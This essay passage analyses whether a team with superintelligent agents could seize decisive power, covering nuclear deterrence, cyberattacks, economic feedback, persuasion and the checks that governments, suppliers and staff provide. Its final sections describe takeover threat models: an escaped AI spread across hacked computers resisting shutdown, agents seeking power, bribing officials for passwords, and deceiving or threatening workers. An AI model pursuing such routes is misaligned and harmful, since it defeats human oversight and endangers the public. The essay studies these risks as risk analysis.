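Nuclear weapons present a harder problem, because even a badly beaten country could use them to destroy the winner's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists three conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military ability would have to increase suddenly or extremely rapidly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. The rivals would have to miss the danger until it was too late to interfere. The AI would also have to undermine existing deterrents, especially the threat of nuclear retaliation. The paper doesn't claim that superintelligence would meet these conditions. It assumes a decisive advantage is possible in order to argue that a race for it would be dangerous even for the winner.

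Nuclear deterrence relies on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that an attacker could defeat this capability in three broad ways. It could destroy all the victim's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles launched in reply.

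Submarines make the first method very difficult. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent for each, it rises to about 90 per cent. That leaves a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The outcomes might not be independent, because a breakthrough in sensors might find all ten submarines or none. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole attack to learn which would happen.

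Many defences require no advanced AI. China and Russia carry missiles on trucks, which they can hide under netting, move more quickly or surround with decoys. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and can survive a direct nuclear hit. If an attack destroyed Britain's government, British submarine commanders would open a letter from the prime minister that may contain orders to retaliate. Missile defence is also extremely expensive. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. The $4.8 billion the team might earn during its lead is about 0.14 per cent of that.

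The main reply is that AI could make all this much cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has protected nuclear deterrence more than the laws of physics have. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm its opponent's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender could build ten interceptors for the price of one missile. Radar and laser satellites might also locate submarines, which underwater drones could then follow. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

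This plan suits a superpower better than a laboratory with a few months' lead. It requires thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors, which other countries could see. They could respond by building more missiles, negotiating limits or sabotaging the leader's AI projects. Pimpale warns that sabotage would work only if they acted before the gap became too large. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that existing deterrents would only delay the leader, and that a country without a comparable AI base would not strengthen them quickly enough. If the first team's lead is short, however, delaying it may be all its opponents need to do.

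Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that very fast AI progress could change their assessment. If AI's ability to find weapons improved faster than governments could adapt, a country could be briefly exposed to attack. That country might not know it was exposed, because an AI that analysed existing satellite images more skilfully would leave no visible trace. A leader would still have to gamble on an untested attack. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and chose not to start a preventive war.

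Most of this debate is about one great power attacking another, but the team has no nuclear weapons. To control the world, it would have to overcome every nuclear-armed state, perhaps including its own. However, it would be harder to deter than a country, since it has no cities that others could attack. A government can threaten another country because it knows where that country is and what its leaders want to protect. It could hardly launch nuclear missiles at a laboratory on its own territory, and an AI running on computers in twenty countries would offer no single target. Nuclear weapons therefore protect governments from one another better than from a hidden team or an escaped AI.

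### Cyberattacks, wealth and persuasion

A cyberattack would suit the team better than a war because it needs only software and computers. The agents could look for weaknesses in banks, power grids and military networks, and the team could attack many of these targets at once. Rivals could use intermediate systems to find and repair the same weaknesses, keep backups offline and run important equipment on separate networks. Winter-Levy expects nuclear command systems to be among the best-protected networks. An attacker would probably need to stay inside them for a long time, risking discovery, and could test its software only on imperfect copies. Hospitals and small companies are much less protected.

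Jumps in the results of the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 cyber tests suggest that AI is quickly getting better at cyberattacks. Pimpale thinks that AI is unlikely to hack nuclear warning systems outright, but that Anthropic's Mythos's skill at finding software weaknesses could help an attacker confuse or delay them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that even wars involving the leading cyber powers had produced few very damaging cyberattacks. Finding a way into a network is also much easier than keeping control of it after its owners discover the intrusion, or using that control to govern people.

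Economic dominance would be less violent but usually slower. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies in which using AI improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. In this model, the leader's advantage can keep growing without an intelligence explosion. This happens if the strengths of these two effects, multiplied together, are greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close by themselves.

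Suppose that, without feedback, the technology gap would close at 15 per cent a year and the gap in use at 20 per cent. If both feedback effects have a strength of 0.2, the leader pulls away, because the product of the two strengths (0.04) is greater than the product of the two closing rates (0.03). But the gap, which the model measures on a logarithmic scale, would take about 26 years to double once it was growing steadily. If both strengths were 1, the top of Sytsma's range, doubling would take about ten months. A software feedback loop could make the gap grow faster still.

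Sytsma also models the competitors as whole economies, with their own factories and populations, and assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers and that its owners can control it. A laboratory would start with a tiny share of the economy and rely on courts and banks to protect its property. If it became threatening, a government could freeze its accounts or take over its assets. In the simulations, rivals gained much more from intervening while the gap was still small. Even a very large economic advantage may not make others obey. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but have had little success in forcing its government to do what they want.

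Persuasion needs even less equipment. Agents could write speeches, impersonate officials or offer bribes, and adapt their approach to each person. Suppose an agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of persuading each of five officials. If the agent needed all five to approve a decision, it would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, but if it needed just one to reveal a password, it would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Persuasion may therefore be more useful for getting into a system than for taking command of an institution. Rules that require several people to approve a dangerous action make taking command harder, and intermediate systems could help officials check identities and claims. These checks would be less useful against a truthful offer that an official wanted to accept.

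### Who could stop the team

Secrecy would protect the team until it did something outsiders noticed. Its own government could then order it to stop, arrest its leaders or seize its data centre. A foreign government would have fewer legal options, but it could use cyberattacks or even missiles. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states avoid seeking AI supremacy because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models similar choices as a simple game between the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other.

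Governments can't deter or stop a project they don't know about. Katzke and Futerman think a national project would be hard to hide, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. They also think the leader would face a dilemma, because rivals may keep up if they can steal its work and may attack if they can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider theft a serious possibility, because AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth can withstand the most determined state attacks.

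A local team that found a simple design change might avoid these problems for a while, because it could run its agents in a data centre that everyone already knew about. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether even great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. Even if they did, they might not act quickly. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants discussed how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who believed that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, but this would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

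*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient instead of relying on an all-out race to be first. Such preparations could help against a secret team because they don't depend on finding it in time. A country that had already repaired its networks and stored spare equipment would be harder to disable in a single attack, whoever carried it out.

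Suppliers could also stop the team. A power company can disconnect a data centre in minutes, and a very large data centre would struggle to replace the electricity. Chip manufacturers could refuse further orders, although this would work more slowly because installed chips would keep running. Neither measure would stop copies of the agents on rented or hacked computers elsewhere. An AI that had spread this way would be much harder to switch off, but it would have less computing power in any one place for training new models.

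The team's own staff would be the first to know what it was planning. They could refuse to help, warn the authorities or shut down the computers. Secrecy weakens this check, because if only 20 employees know about the agents, fewer people can object. And once agents do most of the work, the leaders need less cooperation from the remaining employees.

### Who would end up in control

A government that discovered the project might prefer to use the agents itself. It would already have the army, factories and legal authority that the team most lacks. With the agents too, it would be much closer to a decisive strategic advantage than the team alone. The government would then control the agents, and the team that made the breakthrough might have little influence over how it used them.

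State ownership would leave open who held power within the state. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it an advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup more likely. They argue that such an AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with robotic police and soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or popular rebellions. But until somebody built those robots, any government or company would depend on people who could refuse orders.

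The AI itself could end up in control if its goals differed from the team's and nobody noticed in time. Many goals are easier to achieve with more money, computers and freedom from interference, so an AI might seek power even if nobody had trained it to. The team would have little time to check the AI's goals. Aschenbrenner suggests that a leading team might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, and that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. A team with a four-month lead would have to either lose its lead by pausing for six months or trust agents it didn't fully understand.

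The fastest routes to takeover would also require the team to give its agents the most freedom. People could not approve every step of a cyberattack on thousands of networks, and they would be poor judges of plans made by agents much more capable than they are. If the takeover worked, the agents would hold the passwords, run the computers and understand the new weapons better than anyone on the team. The team could stay in charge only if the agents kept following its orders. But the agents would depend on people to repair power lines, replace broken chips and run factories until machines could do that work. An AI that took control before then would have to keep those people at their jobs by paying them, threatening them or hiding that their orders came from an AI.
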